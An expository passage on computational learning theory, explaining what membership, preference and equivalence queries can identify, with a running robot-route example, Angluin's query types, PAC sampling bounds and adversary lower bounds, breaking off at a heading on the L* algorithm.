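# Learning concepts from membership queries and preference queries: what each can and cannot identify

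## The learner, the teacher and the three kinds of question

Learning from queries is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can learn and what resources it needs to do so. A program, called the learner, tries to identify an unknown set by asking questions of a teacher who can tell what belongs in it. The teacher may be a person with a standard in mind, or software. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, for instance, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) reconstruct a program's input format without seeing its source code. They run the program on strings and note which ones it accepts. The learner chooses each question based on the answers so far, whereas in much of machine learning it is given labelled examples.

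A robot can follow any of eight delivery routes from a depot to a shop, numbered 1 to 8 from shortest to longest. A person would accept routes 1 to 5 and refuse the other three. The robot does not know which routes the person would accept and has to find out by asking.

Each route is an item, meaning one thing the learner can ask about (some papers say "atom" or "instance"). A concept is a set of items, and the target is the set the robot is trying to identify, routes 1 to 5. The concept class is the collection of sets the robot considers possible targets. If the robot knows nothing about what the person cares about, the class contains all 2⁸ = 256 subsets of the eight routes. If it knows that the person judges by length alone and never refuses a route while accepting a longer one, the class contains only nine sets: no routes, the shortest one, the two shortest, and so on up to all eight.

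The smaller class makes learning much faster, but the learner can reach a wrong answer if the target is outside the class. Suppose the person refuses route 3 because it passes a school. A robot working with the nine sets asks about route 5 (yes) and route 6 (no), finds that only "routes 1 to 5" fits both answers, and stops, wrongly treating route 3 as acceptable. The guarantees of the basic theory assume that the target is in the class.

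The version space is the set of concepts in the class that agree with every answer so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, applied the idea to a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy by eliminating each candidate rule that conflicted with a new example. Learning from queries works the same way, except that the learner chooses the examples.

### Membership, preference and equivalence

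In a membership query, the learner asks whether one item is in the target. When the items come from a fixed pool, researchers often call this a label query. Suppose the learner asks, "Would you accept route 6?" and the teacher answers, "No." This answer cuts the 256 candidate sets to 128, since exactly half of them contain route 6. It cuts the nine length-based sets to six, because a person who refuses route 6 for being too long also refuses routes 7 and 8.

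A preference query, or comparison query, is a question which of two items is better. "Route 2 or route 7?" "Route 2." Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, allow four answers:

- the first is better;
- the second is better;
- the two are equal, as two different routes of the same length might be;
- the two are incomparable, as when one route is shorter, the other avoids a dangerous crossing, and the person cannot rank them.

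The four answers come from two yes-or-no facts: whether the first item is at least as good as the second, and whether the second is at least as good as the first. The items are equal if both facts hold and incomparable if neither does. The person in the example ranks routes by length, and no two routes have the same length, so the answer is never "equal" or "incomparable".

The learner needs an assumption linking comparisons to acceptance before it can infer one from the other. Shah and colleagues assume that no item outside the target ranks at or above an item inside it. Under that assumption, the answer "route 2 is better than route 7" rules out the 64 of the 256 sets that contain route 7 but not route 2. "Equal" would rule out the 128 sets that contain exactly one of the two routes, and "incomparable" would rule out none.

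In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole concept and asks whether it is exactly the target. If it isn't, the teacher says "no" and gives a counterexample, which is an item on which the proposal and the target differ. For example, the learner might ask, "Do you accept routes 1 to 4 and no others?", and the teacher might say "no" and give route 5. The teacher need not say which way the two differ, because the learner knows that the proposal left route 5 out and can infer that the target includes it.

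That inference works only because there are two possible labels. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) treats the release of a language model as an equivalence query. The developer deploys a model, users flag a bad reply, and the developer updates the model and deploys it again. A user who flags a reply supplies a counterexample, but usually not the correct reply.

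### Angluin's six queries

The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave the subject its standard vocabulary. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, set out six types of query, five of which take a whole set as their input. With routes 1 to 5 as the target, they look like this:

| Query | Sample question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Is route 6 acceptable? | No |
| Equivalence | Are the acceptable routes exactly 1 to 4? | No: route 5 |
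| Subset | Are routes 4, 5 and 6 all acceptable? | No: route 6 |
| Superset | Do routes 1, 2 and 3 include every acceptable route? | No: route 4 |
| Disjointness | Are routes 6 and 7 both unacceptable? | Yes |
| Exhaustiveness | Is every route other than 6 and 7 acceptable? | No: route 8 |

When several counterexamples exist, as with route 4 or route 5 in the superset row, Angluin lets the teacher give any of them, so a learning method has to work whichever one the teacher returns.

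Preference queries are not on the list, though Angluin's opening example comes close. Its target is the set of ordered pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second, so the membership query "is this pair in the set?" is the same as asking whether the first hand wins. A comparison can therefore be a membership query about an ordering. The robot, however, has to learn the set of acceptable routes, and a ranking from best to worst does not show where the acceptable routes end.

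### Why ask about cases at all

For eight routes, the person could probably just write the rule down, which would be simpler than answering questions. Shah and colleagues point out that writing a formal specification for a robot moving through a building often takes intimate knowledge of both the environment and formal logic, and that people without that training find it hard. Judging a case is easier because its details are already filled in, whereas someone writing a rule has to foresee every case it will apply to.

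Angluin's paper describes an example, Ehud Shapiro's system for debugging Prolog programs. The user has written a faulty program, and so has failed to state the rule correctly, but can still say whether 3 is a member of the list [1, 2]. The system uses such answers to locate the faulty line.

To ask about specific cases, somebody has to produce them, which can be difficult. Angluin gives the example of X-rays of possible tumours. An expert can classify an X-ray, but a program may struggle to generate a simulated one that shows just the features in question, so a more general question might be more reasonable. Shah and colleagues add that people are relatively bad at giving yes-or-no labels and tend to do better with comparisons, which is why they introduce preference queries.

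To answer "yes" truthfully to an equivalence query, the teacher has to be sure that the proposal is right about every item. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect this of an expert. Kanade, in *Computational Learning Theory*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, accepts that expert labellers could answer membership queries but calls the equivalence oracle "a mathematical convenience", and Fernando and colleagues judge equivalence queries almost always infeasible in practice. Yet theorists cannot simply drop them, because when the items are all possible strings and the class is rich enough, any finite number of membership answers leaves infinitely many candidates, and the learner never finds out that it is done.

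### Two standards of success

The usual solution is to relax the standard for success. The stricter standard, exact identification, requires the learner always to stop and name the target exactly, with only one final guess.

Leslie Valiant proposed the looser standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) identification, in 1984. Items are drawn at random from some fixed distribution D, which the learner need not know. The error of a guess is the probability that an item drawn from D is in exactly one of the guess and the target. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it outputs a guess whose error is at most ε. It must do this for every target in the class and every distribution.

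Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition has two tolerances. The learner needs ε because ruling out very rare cases could require seeing practically every item, and δ because a random sample can be unrepresentative by chance.

Suppose the robot needs route 5 on one day in a hundred. The guess "routes 1 to 4" then has an error of 0.01, which is a failure under exact identification but a success under PAC identification with ε = 0.05. That success holds only for this distribution of routes. If a bridge closes and route 5 becomes the only way through, the same guess is wrong every day.

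### Replacing the equivalence query with random tests

Angluin showed that a learner using equivalence queries can do without them if PAC identification is enough. Instead of asking whether its guess is exactly right, the learner draws correctly labelled items at random from D and checks the guess against each. It treats a mismatch as a counterexample from the teacher and continues. If there is no mismatch, it acts as if the teacher had said "yes" and stops.

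The danger is that it stops on a bad guess. Angluin's remedy is to replace the i-th equivalence query with

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉

random draws, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the i-th guess is bad, with an error above ε. Each draw then exposes it with probability greater than ε, and so misses with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that all qᵢ draws miss is below (1 − ε) to the power qᵢ, which is at most e to the power −εqᵢ, and putting in the formula for qᵢ brings this down to δ/2ⁱ. The first test therefore lets a bad guess through with probability at most δ/2, the second with probability at most δ/4, the third δ/8. However many tests the learner runs, these add up to no more than δ.

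The formula includes i because each new test is another chance to accept a bad hypothesis, so later tests must be stricter to keep the total probability of doing so bounded. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first test takes 74 draws, the tenth 199 and the hundredth 1,447.

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020) avoid that growth in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*. They noticed that the failure probabilities allowed for the separate tests need not halve each time, as long as they sum to at most δ. They allow the i-th test a failure probability of δ/(i(i + 1)), so the number of draws grows with the logarithm of i instead of with i itself. At the same tolerances, the tenth test needs at most 154 draws and the hundredth at most 245.

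How much work random testing takes depends on where the labels come from. If users flag errors in the course of ordinary use, the learner may get labels without asking anyone extra questions. If a person has to judge each sampled item, every draw is another membership query, and it would make no sense to ask 74 questions about eight routes when eight questions settle the matter exactly. Yarullin and Obiedkov tested their learner on a table of animals and their yes-or-no features, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. It put 248,305 questions to its oracle under Angluin's schedule and 45,836 under the improved one. Attribute exploration, an older exact method that uses no random tests, needed 101. Attribute exploration can do worse when there are very many rules to find, but random testing clearly doesn't save questions in every domain.

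Learners that rely on comparisons also need a test for when to stop. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm in which the teacher checks a proposed automaton (a simple machine that reads a sequence symbol by symbol) on random sequences and returns one that the automaton gets wrong.

### Whether, and how many

A target is identifiable if the answers to all the permitted questions, however many, determine it. Identifiability is distinct from query complexity, which is the number of questions the learner needs to identify the target. Theorists usually state query complexity for the worst case.

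In the route example, a robot that starts with 256 candidate sets and hears the person's ranking of all 28 pairs of the eight routes still has nine sets left. Further comparisons cannot narrow these down, because the robot has already heard them all. Membership queries can always narrow a finite class to one candidate, because whenever two candidates remain, some route is in one but not the other, and the robot can ask about that route. The remaining question is how many queries this takes.

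The number of queries needed can depend on the teacher as well as on the type of question. Suppose the person accepts exactly one of the eight routes, and the robot may only propose single routes in its equivalence queries. An unhelpful teacher can answer "is it route 3?" with "no, route 3 is not acceptable", and can reject up to seven proposals this way. Braverman and colleagues compare this teacher with one who picks the counterexample at random. A wrong proposal differs from the target on just two routes, the proposed one and the right one, so half the time the counterexample is the right route. The robot can identify the target with either teacher, but with the random one the expected number of proposals stays below a fixed bound however many routes there are.

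## Deciding whether the questions can identify the target at all

Before estimating how many questions to ask, a learner needs to know whether the answers could ever identify the target. It can check this by comparing the concepts in its class two at a time. If every permitted question gets the same answer under both concepts, the learner can't tell them apart, no matter how many questions it asks or how well it chooses them.

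Comparisons complicate the test slightly because the target may not determine the answer. Whether the person accepts route 6 depends only on the target, so each concept fits exactly one answer to a membership query. But two people can accept the same five routes and disagree about whether route 1 beats route 2, so a concept can fit more than one answer to a comparison. The learner can discard a concept only on hearing an answer that conflicts with it. The teacher's answers identify the target if every other concept in the class conflicts with at least one of them.

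### Membership queries separate any two sets

Membership queries can always distinguish two different sets, because the learner can ask about an item that only one of them contains. Each such question rules out at least one concept, so identifying the target in a class of N concepts takes at most N − 1 questions. It may take far fewer. For the 256 sets of routes, the limit is 255 questions, but eight are enough.

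Membership answers identify which items are in a set, but not the rule that selects them. Suppose one candidate rule is "no longer than 3 kilometres" and another is "no longer than 40 minutes", and both admit only routes 1 to 5. Every membership query about the eight routes then gets the same answer under both rules. The difference matters only if a new route opens on which the rules disagree, such as one that is under 3 kilometres but takes more than 40 minutes.

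A learner that needs the label of only one item can often stop before the examples identify the whole concept. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of how language models recover a concept from labelled examples in a prompt, calculates when the examples leave only one possible label for a test item. In the 95 sequences long enough to identify the whole concept, the examples determined the labels of 82.4% of test items before they identified the concept. They determined the other 17.6% only when they ruled out the last rival concept.

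However, membership queries don't reveal the ranking inside the set. A robot that has all eight labels still doesn't know how the person orders the five accepted routes (120 possibilities, ignoring ties) or the three refused ones (six), so 720 rankings remain even if every accepted route ranks above every refused one. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) treats a label as the sign of a hidden score. Items scoring 10 and 1,000 both get a "yes", and only a comparison can show which is better. This matters if the robot needs to find the best route, not just an acceptable one. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with comparisons, describes ratings as inefficient for ordering items of similar quality. Comparisons are far better for ordering such items once the learner knows which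 ones are contenders.

Sometimes labels carry no information about the target. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) gives an example in which the learner wants to estimate a parameter of the distribution its samples come from. Every sample gets a positive quality label whatever the parameter is, so the labels add nothing to the samples. Comparisons between pairs of samples do depend on the parameter, and with n samples they let the learner estimate it with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When the target is the set itself, membership queries can always distinguish two candidates, because two different sets label at least one item differently.

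### What each answer to a comparison rules out

Shah and colleagues put their assumption, that no refused item ranks at or above an accepted one, into a formula. Write x ≤ y for "y is at least as good as x", and let φ(x) be 1 if x is in the target and 0 if it is not. An ordering respects membership if, for every pair of items,

x ≤ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

The only way to break this rule is to have φ(x) = 1 and φ(y) = 0, which means that the set contains the worse item and leaves out the better one. Each of the four possible answers tells the learner which of x ≤ y and y ≤ x hold, and so which sets break the rule:

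| Answer | What holds | Sets it rules out | Sets left of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is better | x ≤ y only | Those with x but not y | 192 |
| x is better | y ≤ x only | Those with y but not x | 192 |
| Equal | Both | Those with exactly one of the two | 128 |
| Incomparable | Neither | None | 256 |

If the person says "route 2 is better than route 7", the robot learns that route 2 is acceptable if route 7 is. The person may still accept both, refuse both, or accept only route 2, so a strict answer does not give the label of either item. "Equal" is more informative than a strict answer because it means that both routes have the same label.

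An answer of "incomparable" rules out nothing, because the rule applies only where x ≤ y or y ≤ x. The robot would therefore learn nothing from a teacher who gave that answer to all 28 comparisons, even though the teacher would satisfy the condition.

Allowing the answer "incomparable" is still better than forcing a choice. Suppose the person refuses route 3 because it passes a school, accepts the longer route 5, and cannot rank the two. If the form has only two buttons and the person clicks route 3, the robot discards every set that contains route 5 but not route 3, including the target. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects to forced comparisons on similar grounds, because they record an undecided answer the same way as a decisive one, whether the person was torn over something important or thought the difference too small to matter.

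The empty set and the full set are consistent with any answer the teacher gives to a comparison. For the empty set φ is 0 everywhere, and for the full set it is 1 everywhere, so φ(x) ≤ φ(y) always holds. Someone who would accept all eight routes can therefore give the same 28 answers as someone who would refuse them all. This happens easily in practice. For example, the instructions for a user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) require participants to select the image they prefer from each pair, even if they like neither, so we cannot tell from their clicks whether they liked both images or neither.

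### A full ranking leaves n + 1 cut-offs

Suppose the teacher strictly ranks all n items from best to worst, and the learner hears every comparison. A set is consistent with the comparisons only if, for each item it contains, it also contains every better item. The consistent sets are therefore the top k items for k = 0, 1, ..., n, which makes n + 1 sets if the class contains them all. For the eight routes, these are the nine length-based sets.

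The same structure appears in approval voting, in which each voter approves as many candidates as they like. *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020) quotes Brams's definition that a ballot is sincere if, whenever the voter approves a candidate, they also approve every candidate they prefer to that one. This is the membership-respecting condition for a strict ranking. In the paper's example, a voter values candidate A at 0.4, C at 0.2, D at 0.01 and B at 0. The sincere ballots are {A}, {A, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D}. Including the blank ballot, there are five, one more than the number of candidates.

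Comparisons cannot reveal the cut-off because they depend only on differences between scores. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, suppose that each item has a score and that the target contains the items with positive scores. Adding the same number to every score can change the target but leaves every comparison the same. For example, if routes 1 to 8 have scores of 4.5, 3.5, and so on down to −2.5, routes 1 to 5 are acceptable. Adding 2 to each score makes routes 1 to 7 acceptable without changing the ranking. Knowing how much better one route is than another would not help either, since route 2 beats route 7 by five points in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that a learner therefore needs at least as many labels as it takes to find a threshold on a line, however many comparisons it makes.

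With nine candidates left, the robot cannot yet classify any route with certainty. The empty set and the full set both survive, and they disagree about every route. The confidence region, which Kane and colleagues define as the items on which all surviving concepts agree, is therefore empty. The robot knows which route the person likes best, but not whether the person would accept it.

The mild assumption that the person finds at least one route acceptable solves this problem by ruling out the empty set. The other eight sets all contain route 1, so the robot can take that route without asking anything more. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) describes each voter by a ranking and a separate threshold, and similarly assumes that every voter finds at least one candidate acceptable.

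To identify the whole target, the robot has to ask some membership queries, and knowing the ranking lets it choose them by binary search. It asks about route 4 (yes), which leaves the sets ending at 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. It then asks about route 6 (no), which leaves those ending at 4 or 5. Finally, it asks about route 5 (yes), so the target must be routes 1 to 5. For eight routes, this takes at most four questions.

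The method assumes that the person judges each route independently of the others. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou model voters who approve a candidate only if it is acceptable and better than every candidate they saw earlier. A person like that would say yes to route 4, no to route 6, and then no to route 5, because route 4 was better. The robot would wrongly settle on routes 1 to 4. Asking from worst to best avoids the error, since each new route is then better than all the earlier ones, but it rules out binary search. The rule is a deliberately simple model of anchoring, though Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite field evidence that evaluators judge a candidate more harshly when the others they see are stronger.

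More candidate sets remain if the person cannot compare some of the routes. Suppose four routes cross a bridge and four go through a tunnel, and the person can rank each group by length but cannot compare a bridge route with a tunnel route. Each group has five possible cut-offs, so 5 × 5 = 25 candidate sets remain. The robot then needs a binary search in each group, which takes at most six membership queries in total.

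The number of surviving candidates does not determine how many more questions the learner needs. Separating nine nested sets takes few questions because a single answer can remove about half of them. Kane and colleagues construct a class of n + 1 concepts in which one contains none of n points and each of the others contains exactly one. All of them order the points identically by distance from the boundary, so comparing distances rules out nothing. (Distance ignores which side of the boundary a point is on, so this ordering does not respect membership.) With eight points, the learner also starts with nine candidates, but each "no" to a membership query removes only one, so it may need all eight questions.

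### Classes that comparisons alone can settle

The n + 1 cut-offs remain only if the class contains them. Suppose the robot knows that the person either wants short trips and accepts routes 1 to 5, or wants scenic ones and accepts routes 4 to 8. It asks, "Route 2 or route 7?" The answer "route 2" rules out the scenic set, which contains route 7 but not route 2, so the robot has identified the target without a membership query. "Route 7" would have ruled out the short-trip set. "Equal" would have ruled out both and shown that the target was not in the class.

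Shah and colleagues give a general rule that if each of two concepts contains an item the other lacks, and the teacher can compare those two items, the comparison is certain to eliminate at least one of the concepts. The rule does not apply to routes 1 to 5 and routes 1 to 6, because the smaller set has no item that the larger one lacks.

This extends to whole classes. If the teacher can compare every pair of items, the answers are certain to identify the target if and only if no concept in the class contains another. Any concept consistent with a complete ranking consists of all the items from the top down to some point, so if two concepts are consistent with it, one must contain the other. A class without such pairs can therefore have only one consistent concept. Conversely, if one concept does contain another, the teacher might rank the items in the smaller concept first, the rest of the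 larger concept next, and all other items last. Both concepts would then be consistent with every comparison.

A class in which all the sets have the same size meets this requirement. If the robot knows that the person accepts exactly five routes, it starts with 56 candidates, and the full ranking leaves only one, the set of the top five. Finding the top K items is the same kind of problem, because the learner knows K in advance and a ranking is enough. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, contrast this with their own problem, in which the learner must find every item whose average score reaches a given threshold without knowing how many there are. They note that comparisons can at best rank the items, so the learner must also assess some of them directly.

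### When a tie means the same side of the line

So far the person has ranked the acceptable routes by length. Other people may care only about arriving on time, so that all the on-time routes are equally good and all the late ones equally useless. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) uses the voting theorists' term for such preferences, "dichotomous", which means that the voter sorts the candidates into at most two groups and is indifferent within each.

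With coarse preferences, x ≤ y holds if and only if φ(x) ≤ φ(y). A tie therefore means that the two items have the same label, and a strict answer means that they have different labels. The answer "route 2 is better than route 7" shows that route 2 is acceptable and route 7 is not. This rules out 192 of the 256 sets, compared with 64 under fine-grained preferences.

After one strict answer between routes 2 and 7, comparing any other route with either of them gives the robot the same information as a membership query. If it compares route 4 with route 2, "equal" means that route 4 is acceptable and "route 2 is better" means that it is not. Route 7 works just as well, except that a tie with it means "refused".

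The robot could compare route 1 with each of the other seven. Routes 2 to 5 tie with it and routes 6 to 8 lose to it, so the target is routes 1 to 5. This works for any target except the empty set and the full set, both of which produce seven ties. *The Expanding Approvals Rule* likewise treats complete indifference as something that could mean approving everyone or no one. One membership query about any route distinguishes the two cases. Eight membership queries would have been enough, so coarse preferences save hardly any questions here, but they let the person answer almost all of them as comparisons.

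The robot has to know that the preferences are coarse, and the answers cannot always show it. Suppose the person ties routes 1 to 5, ties routes 6 to 8, and prefers any of the first five to any of the last three. If the preferences are coarse, the target must be routes 1 to 5. But someone who would accept all eight routes, and cares only whether a trip takes more than half an hour, could give the same answers. If the robot assumes only that preferences respect membership, three sets remain possible: none of the routes, routes 1 to 5, and all eight. Choosing among them takes up to two membership queries, about route 1 and route 8.

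Mistaking fine preferences for coarse ones is easier to detect. If the person says that route 1 is better than route 2, the coarse reading implies that route 2 is unacceptable. If they then say that route 2 is better than route 3, the coarse reading implies that route 2 is acceptable. Comparing any three items in strict order this way produces the same contradiction.

Fine preferences are probably more common. Lee (2017), in *How long is a piece of string?*, accepts that approval ballots are adequate for voters with dichotomous preferences but calls the assumption that voters have such preferences unrealistic in many settings. The robot could try to get coarse answers by asking, "Is one of these routes acceptable and the other not?" But the person would then have to judge both routes against their standard, which comparisons were supposed to spare them.

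### If preferences do not respect membership

People can prefer an item that fails their own standard, particularly when the standard concerns one quality and the preference reflects several. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians choose between two answers to a medical question and score both against a rubric. The paper tests whether preference follows their safety judgements by looking for cases in which the chosen answer does not get the higher score. It concludes that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. If a learner is trying to identify the set of safe answers, a single preference for an unsafe answer over a safe one eliminates the true target.

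The same thing could happen with the routes. Suppose the person finds route 6 prettier than route 5 and ranks it higher, but still refuses it as too long. The ranking is now 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7, 8. This ranking leaves nine possible cut-offs, none of which gives the correct set, routes 1 to 5. A binary search asks about the fourth route in the ranking (route 4, yes), the sixth (route 5, yes) and the seventh (route 7, no). The robot never asks about route 6 and wrongly concludes that routes 1 to 6 are all acceptable.

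The robot cannot detect the problem from comparisons alone if the class includes the empty set or the full set, because both are consistent with any comparison answers. To detect it, the robot would have to learn that route 5 is acceptable, route 6 is not, and the person prefers route 6.

A weaker condition, from Xu and colleagues' paper on thresholding, allows some of these violations. It requires only that each item in the target have a better chance of beating a randomly chosen rival than any item outside the target has. Suppose the person ranks the routes by length, except that they prefer route 8 to route 1. Under the membership-respecting condition, that one answer rules out the target. Under the weaker condition it does not, because routes 1 to 5 have 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3 wins and routes 6 to 8 have 2, 1 and 1, so every acceptable route still has more wins than any unacceptable one. Swapping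 routes 5 and 6 in the ranking would violate the weaker condition too, because route 6 would then have three wins and route 5 only two.

### Closing the gaps

The table assumes that answers are truthful and that the learner may ask every permitted question about n items. "Fine" comparisons never rank a non-member above a member, and they come from a strict ranking except where the table mentions incomparable pairs.

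| Questions and assumption | What they identify | What stays open | Cheapest addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership queries, any class | The target | The order among accepted items and among refused items | Comparisons between items with the same label |
| Comparisons, no assumed link to acceptance | The ranking | Everything about the target | A membership query about each item |
| Fine comparisons, all cut-offs in the class | The ranking; the target is its top k items | Which of n + 1 cut-offs is right | Membership queries by binary search: at most 4 for 8 items |
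| Fine comparisons, at least one item acceptable | Also that the best item is in the target | Which of n cut-offs is right | Binary search: at most 3 for 8 items |
| Fine comparisons, no concept contains another | The target | Nothing | None |
| Fine comparisons within groups, incomparable across them | The ranking within each group | The cut-off in each group | A binary search in each group: at most 6 for two groups of 4 |
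| Coarse comparisons, where a tie means the same side | The target, unless every item ties | If all tie, whether the target is everything or nothing | One membership query about any item |

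## Estimating how many membership queries are needed

Once the robot knows the person's ranking, it needs at most four membership queries to find the right cut-off among the nine candidates. No method can guarantee fewer. Each answer splits the remaining candidates into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group remains, which leaves at least five of the nine after one answer, three after two, and two after three. In general, q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q candidates, so identifying the target in a class of N concepts takes at least log₂ N membership queries, rounded up (the information bound).

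Choosing questions at random hardly changes the bound. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives a bound of log₂ N − 1 for randomised learners that only have to be right with probability 3/4.

Binary search finds the right one of n + 1 cut-offs in at most log₂(n + 1) questions, rounded up, which exactly matches the information bound. It needs at most 10 questions for 1,000 routes and 20 for a million. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) uses the proof assistant Agda to verify an upper bound for binary search.

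### When each "no" removes one candidate

Other classes take far more questions than the information bound. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the bound is 14 questions. But if each try only shows whether the lock opens, identifying the right code can take 9,999 tries.

Angluin proves this for a target that is a single binary string of length n. There are 2ⁿ candidates, so the information bound is n membership queries, but the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 20, the bound is 20 queries and the learner may need 1,048,575.

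The proof uses an adversary, a teacher who does not choose the target in advance. The adversary keeps a list of the strings that are still possible. As long as the list has at least two strings, the adversary answers "no" to every membership query and crosses off the queried string. Every answer is true of every string left on the list, so the learner cannot tell this teacher from one who chose a target at the start. Each question removes at most one string, so cutting the list from 2ⁿ strings to one takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

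Equivalence queries limited to single strings do not help, since the adversary can reject them one by one, as the unhelpful teacher did with single routes. One superset query would identify the target. If the learner asks whether {x} includes the whole target and the answer is "no", the only possible counterexample is the target string.

### Sets with a common core

The same argument works for many other classes. Suppose the robot knows that the person accepts routes 1 and 2 and exactly one of the other six. Any two of the six candidate sets share only routes 1 and 2.

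Angluin's lemma covers any N different sets in which every pair has the same intersection, written L∩. It states that a learner needs at least N − 1 queries in the worst case, even if it can use subset queries and yes-or-no equivalence queries as well as membership queries. The adversary answers as follows:

- For an item in L∩, "yes". Every candidate contains the item, so this removes nothing.
- For an item outside L∩, "no". At most one candidate contains it, because an item in two candidates would be in their intersection.
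- For a proposed concept, "no". This removes at most the proposal itself.
- For a subset query, "yes" if the set lies inside L∩. Otherwise the adversary says "no" and gives an item outside L∩, which at most one candidate contains.

Each "no" answer removes at most one candidate, so the robot may need five questions to identify the right set among its six, though the information-theoretic lower bound is three.

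Counterexamples to equivalence queries can let the learner finish in fewer queries than this bound. If the robot may propose routes 1 and 2 alone, the teacher has to reply with the third acceptable route. Angluin's second lemma shows that the bound of N − 1 still holds if L∩ is not in the class and the learner may propose only concepts in the class. The adversary can then answer each proposal with an item on which the proposal and L∩ differ, which again removes at most one candidate.

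Angluin also describes a class, devised by a seminar at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that takes N − 1 queries even when the learner can use all six query types. Each of its N sets contains exactly one of N "x" points and all but one of N "y" points. The x points limit what subset queries reveal, and the y points do the same for superset queries. The adversary can answer disjointness queries with a further point that belongs to every set, and exhaustiveness queries with another that belongs to none, so these replies don't help identify the target set.

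### Between the two extremes

Bshouty's survey describes the extended teaching dimension, E, which helps estimate the number of membership queries needed for any finite class. Each way of labelling the items "yes" or "no", even one that matches no concept in the class, has a smallest set of labels that at most one concept matches. E is the size of that set for the labelling that requires the most labels.

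The learner needs at least E queries, because a teacher can answer according to the worst labelling, and the learner cannot stop while two concepts still fit the answers. If E is at least 2, the learner needs at most (2E / log₂ E) × log₂ N queries.

For the nine length-based sets, E is 2. Labelling route 5 "yes" and route 6 "no" leaves one set, and labelling a route "no" but the next longer one "yes" leaves none. The upper bound is therefore 4 log₂ N, a small multiple of the number of queries binary search needs. For single strings, the worst labelling is "no" for every string. Leaving one candidate takes N − 1 of those labels, so E is N − 1.

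Estimating roughly how many questions are needed is easier than finding the best ones. Even when every item and concept is listed, finding a strategy with the fewest questions is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can always do it unless P = NP. A simple alternative is to ask about whichever item splits the remaining candidates most evenly. Bshouty reports that this takes at most ln N times as many questions as the best strategy.

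### What equivalence queries add

The information bound applies only to yes-or-no answers. A counterexample can give the learner much more information because it is one of many possible items. Suppose the person accepts exactly one of the eight routes and the robot may propose any set. If the robot proposes the empty set, the only possible counterexample is the acceptable route. One equivalence query is therefore enough to find the route, while finding it with membership queries can take seven.

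Angluin describes a general strategy of this kind, the majority vote. The learner proposes the set of items that more than half of the surviving concepts contain. Any counterexample eliminates at least half of the survivors, because at least half of them misclassify it. The learner needs about log₂ N equivalence queries for any finite class, including those that require the most membership queries.

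With the nine length-based sets, the robot first proposes routes 1 to 4, since at least five of the nine sets contain each of them. The teacher returns route 5, which leaves the sets ending at 5, 6, 7 and 8. The robot then proposes routes 1 to 6, because only half of the remaining sets contain route 7. The teacher returns route 6, which leaves only the set of routes 1 to 5.

A learner that may propose only concepts in the class can't use this strategy when the majority set isn't one of them. Keeping a list of the surviving concepts also takes a lot of computation, and Angluin calls it infeasible for most domains.

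For some classes, the learner can find the majority vote without listing the candidate formulas. One such class is the ANDs of clauses in which each clause is an OR of at most k features or their negations. The learner can start with the AND of all such clauses and delete every clause that a counterexample proves wrong. Angluin shows that the result always equals the majority vote. With n features, this takes at most about (2n + 1)ᵏ equivalence queries.

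### Learning an OR of ANDs

The two kinds of query work well together on monotone DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs without negation. Suppose each route may be lit, paved, flat or quiet, and the person accepts a route if it is either flat or both lit and paved. This formula has two terms, "flat" and "lit and paved". Because it has no negations, adding a feature never makes an acceptable route unacceptable.

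Angluin's algorithm finds one term at a time:

1. The robot begins with a proposal that accepts nothing. The teacher returns an acceptable route that is lit, paved and quiet.
2. The robot asks about the same route with one feature removed. Without "lit" the answer is "no", so it keeps "lit". Without "paved" the answer is again "no". Without "quiet" it is "yes", so it drops "quiet". The term is "lit and paved".
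3. It proposes "lit and paved", and the teacher returns a route that is flat and lit. The robot finds that it can drop "lit" but not "flat", so the second term is "flat".
4. It proposes "lit and paved, or flat", and the teacher says "yes".

This took three equivalence queries and five membership queries. For a formula with m terms over n features, the algorithm needs at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. With 20 features and five terms, it needs at most 106 queries to learn how to classify all 1,048,576 combinations of features.

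Each counterexample gives the learner an acceptable route that the current proposal misses, and the learner then uses membership queries to find which of the route's features matter. Without counterexamples, the learner may have to find such a route by trial and error. Angluin proves this with a class that has n pairs of features. The person accepts any route with both features of some pair, and also accepts one secret selection of exactly one feature from each pair. Routes with a complete pair are always accepted, so asking about them gives no information about the secret selection, and every other route tests at most one selection. Since there are 2ⁿ possible selections, the common-core lemma gives a lower bound of 2ⁿ − 1 queries when the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no".

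### L*: learning a finite automaton

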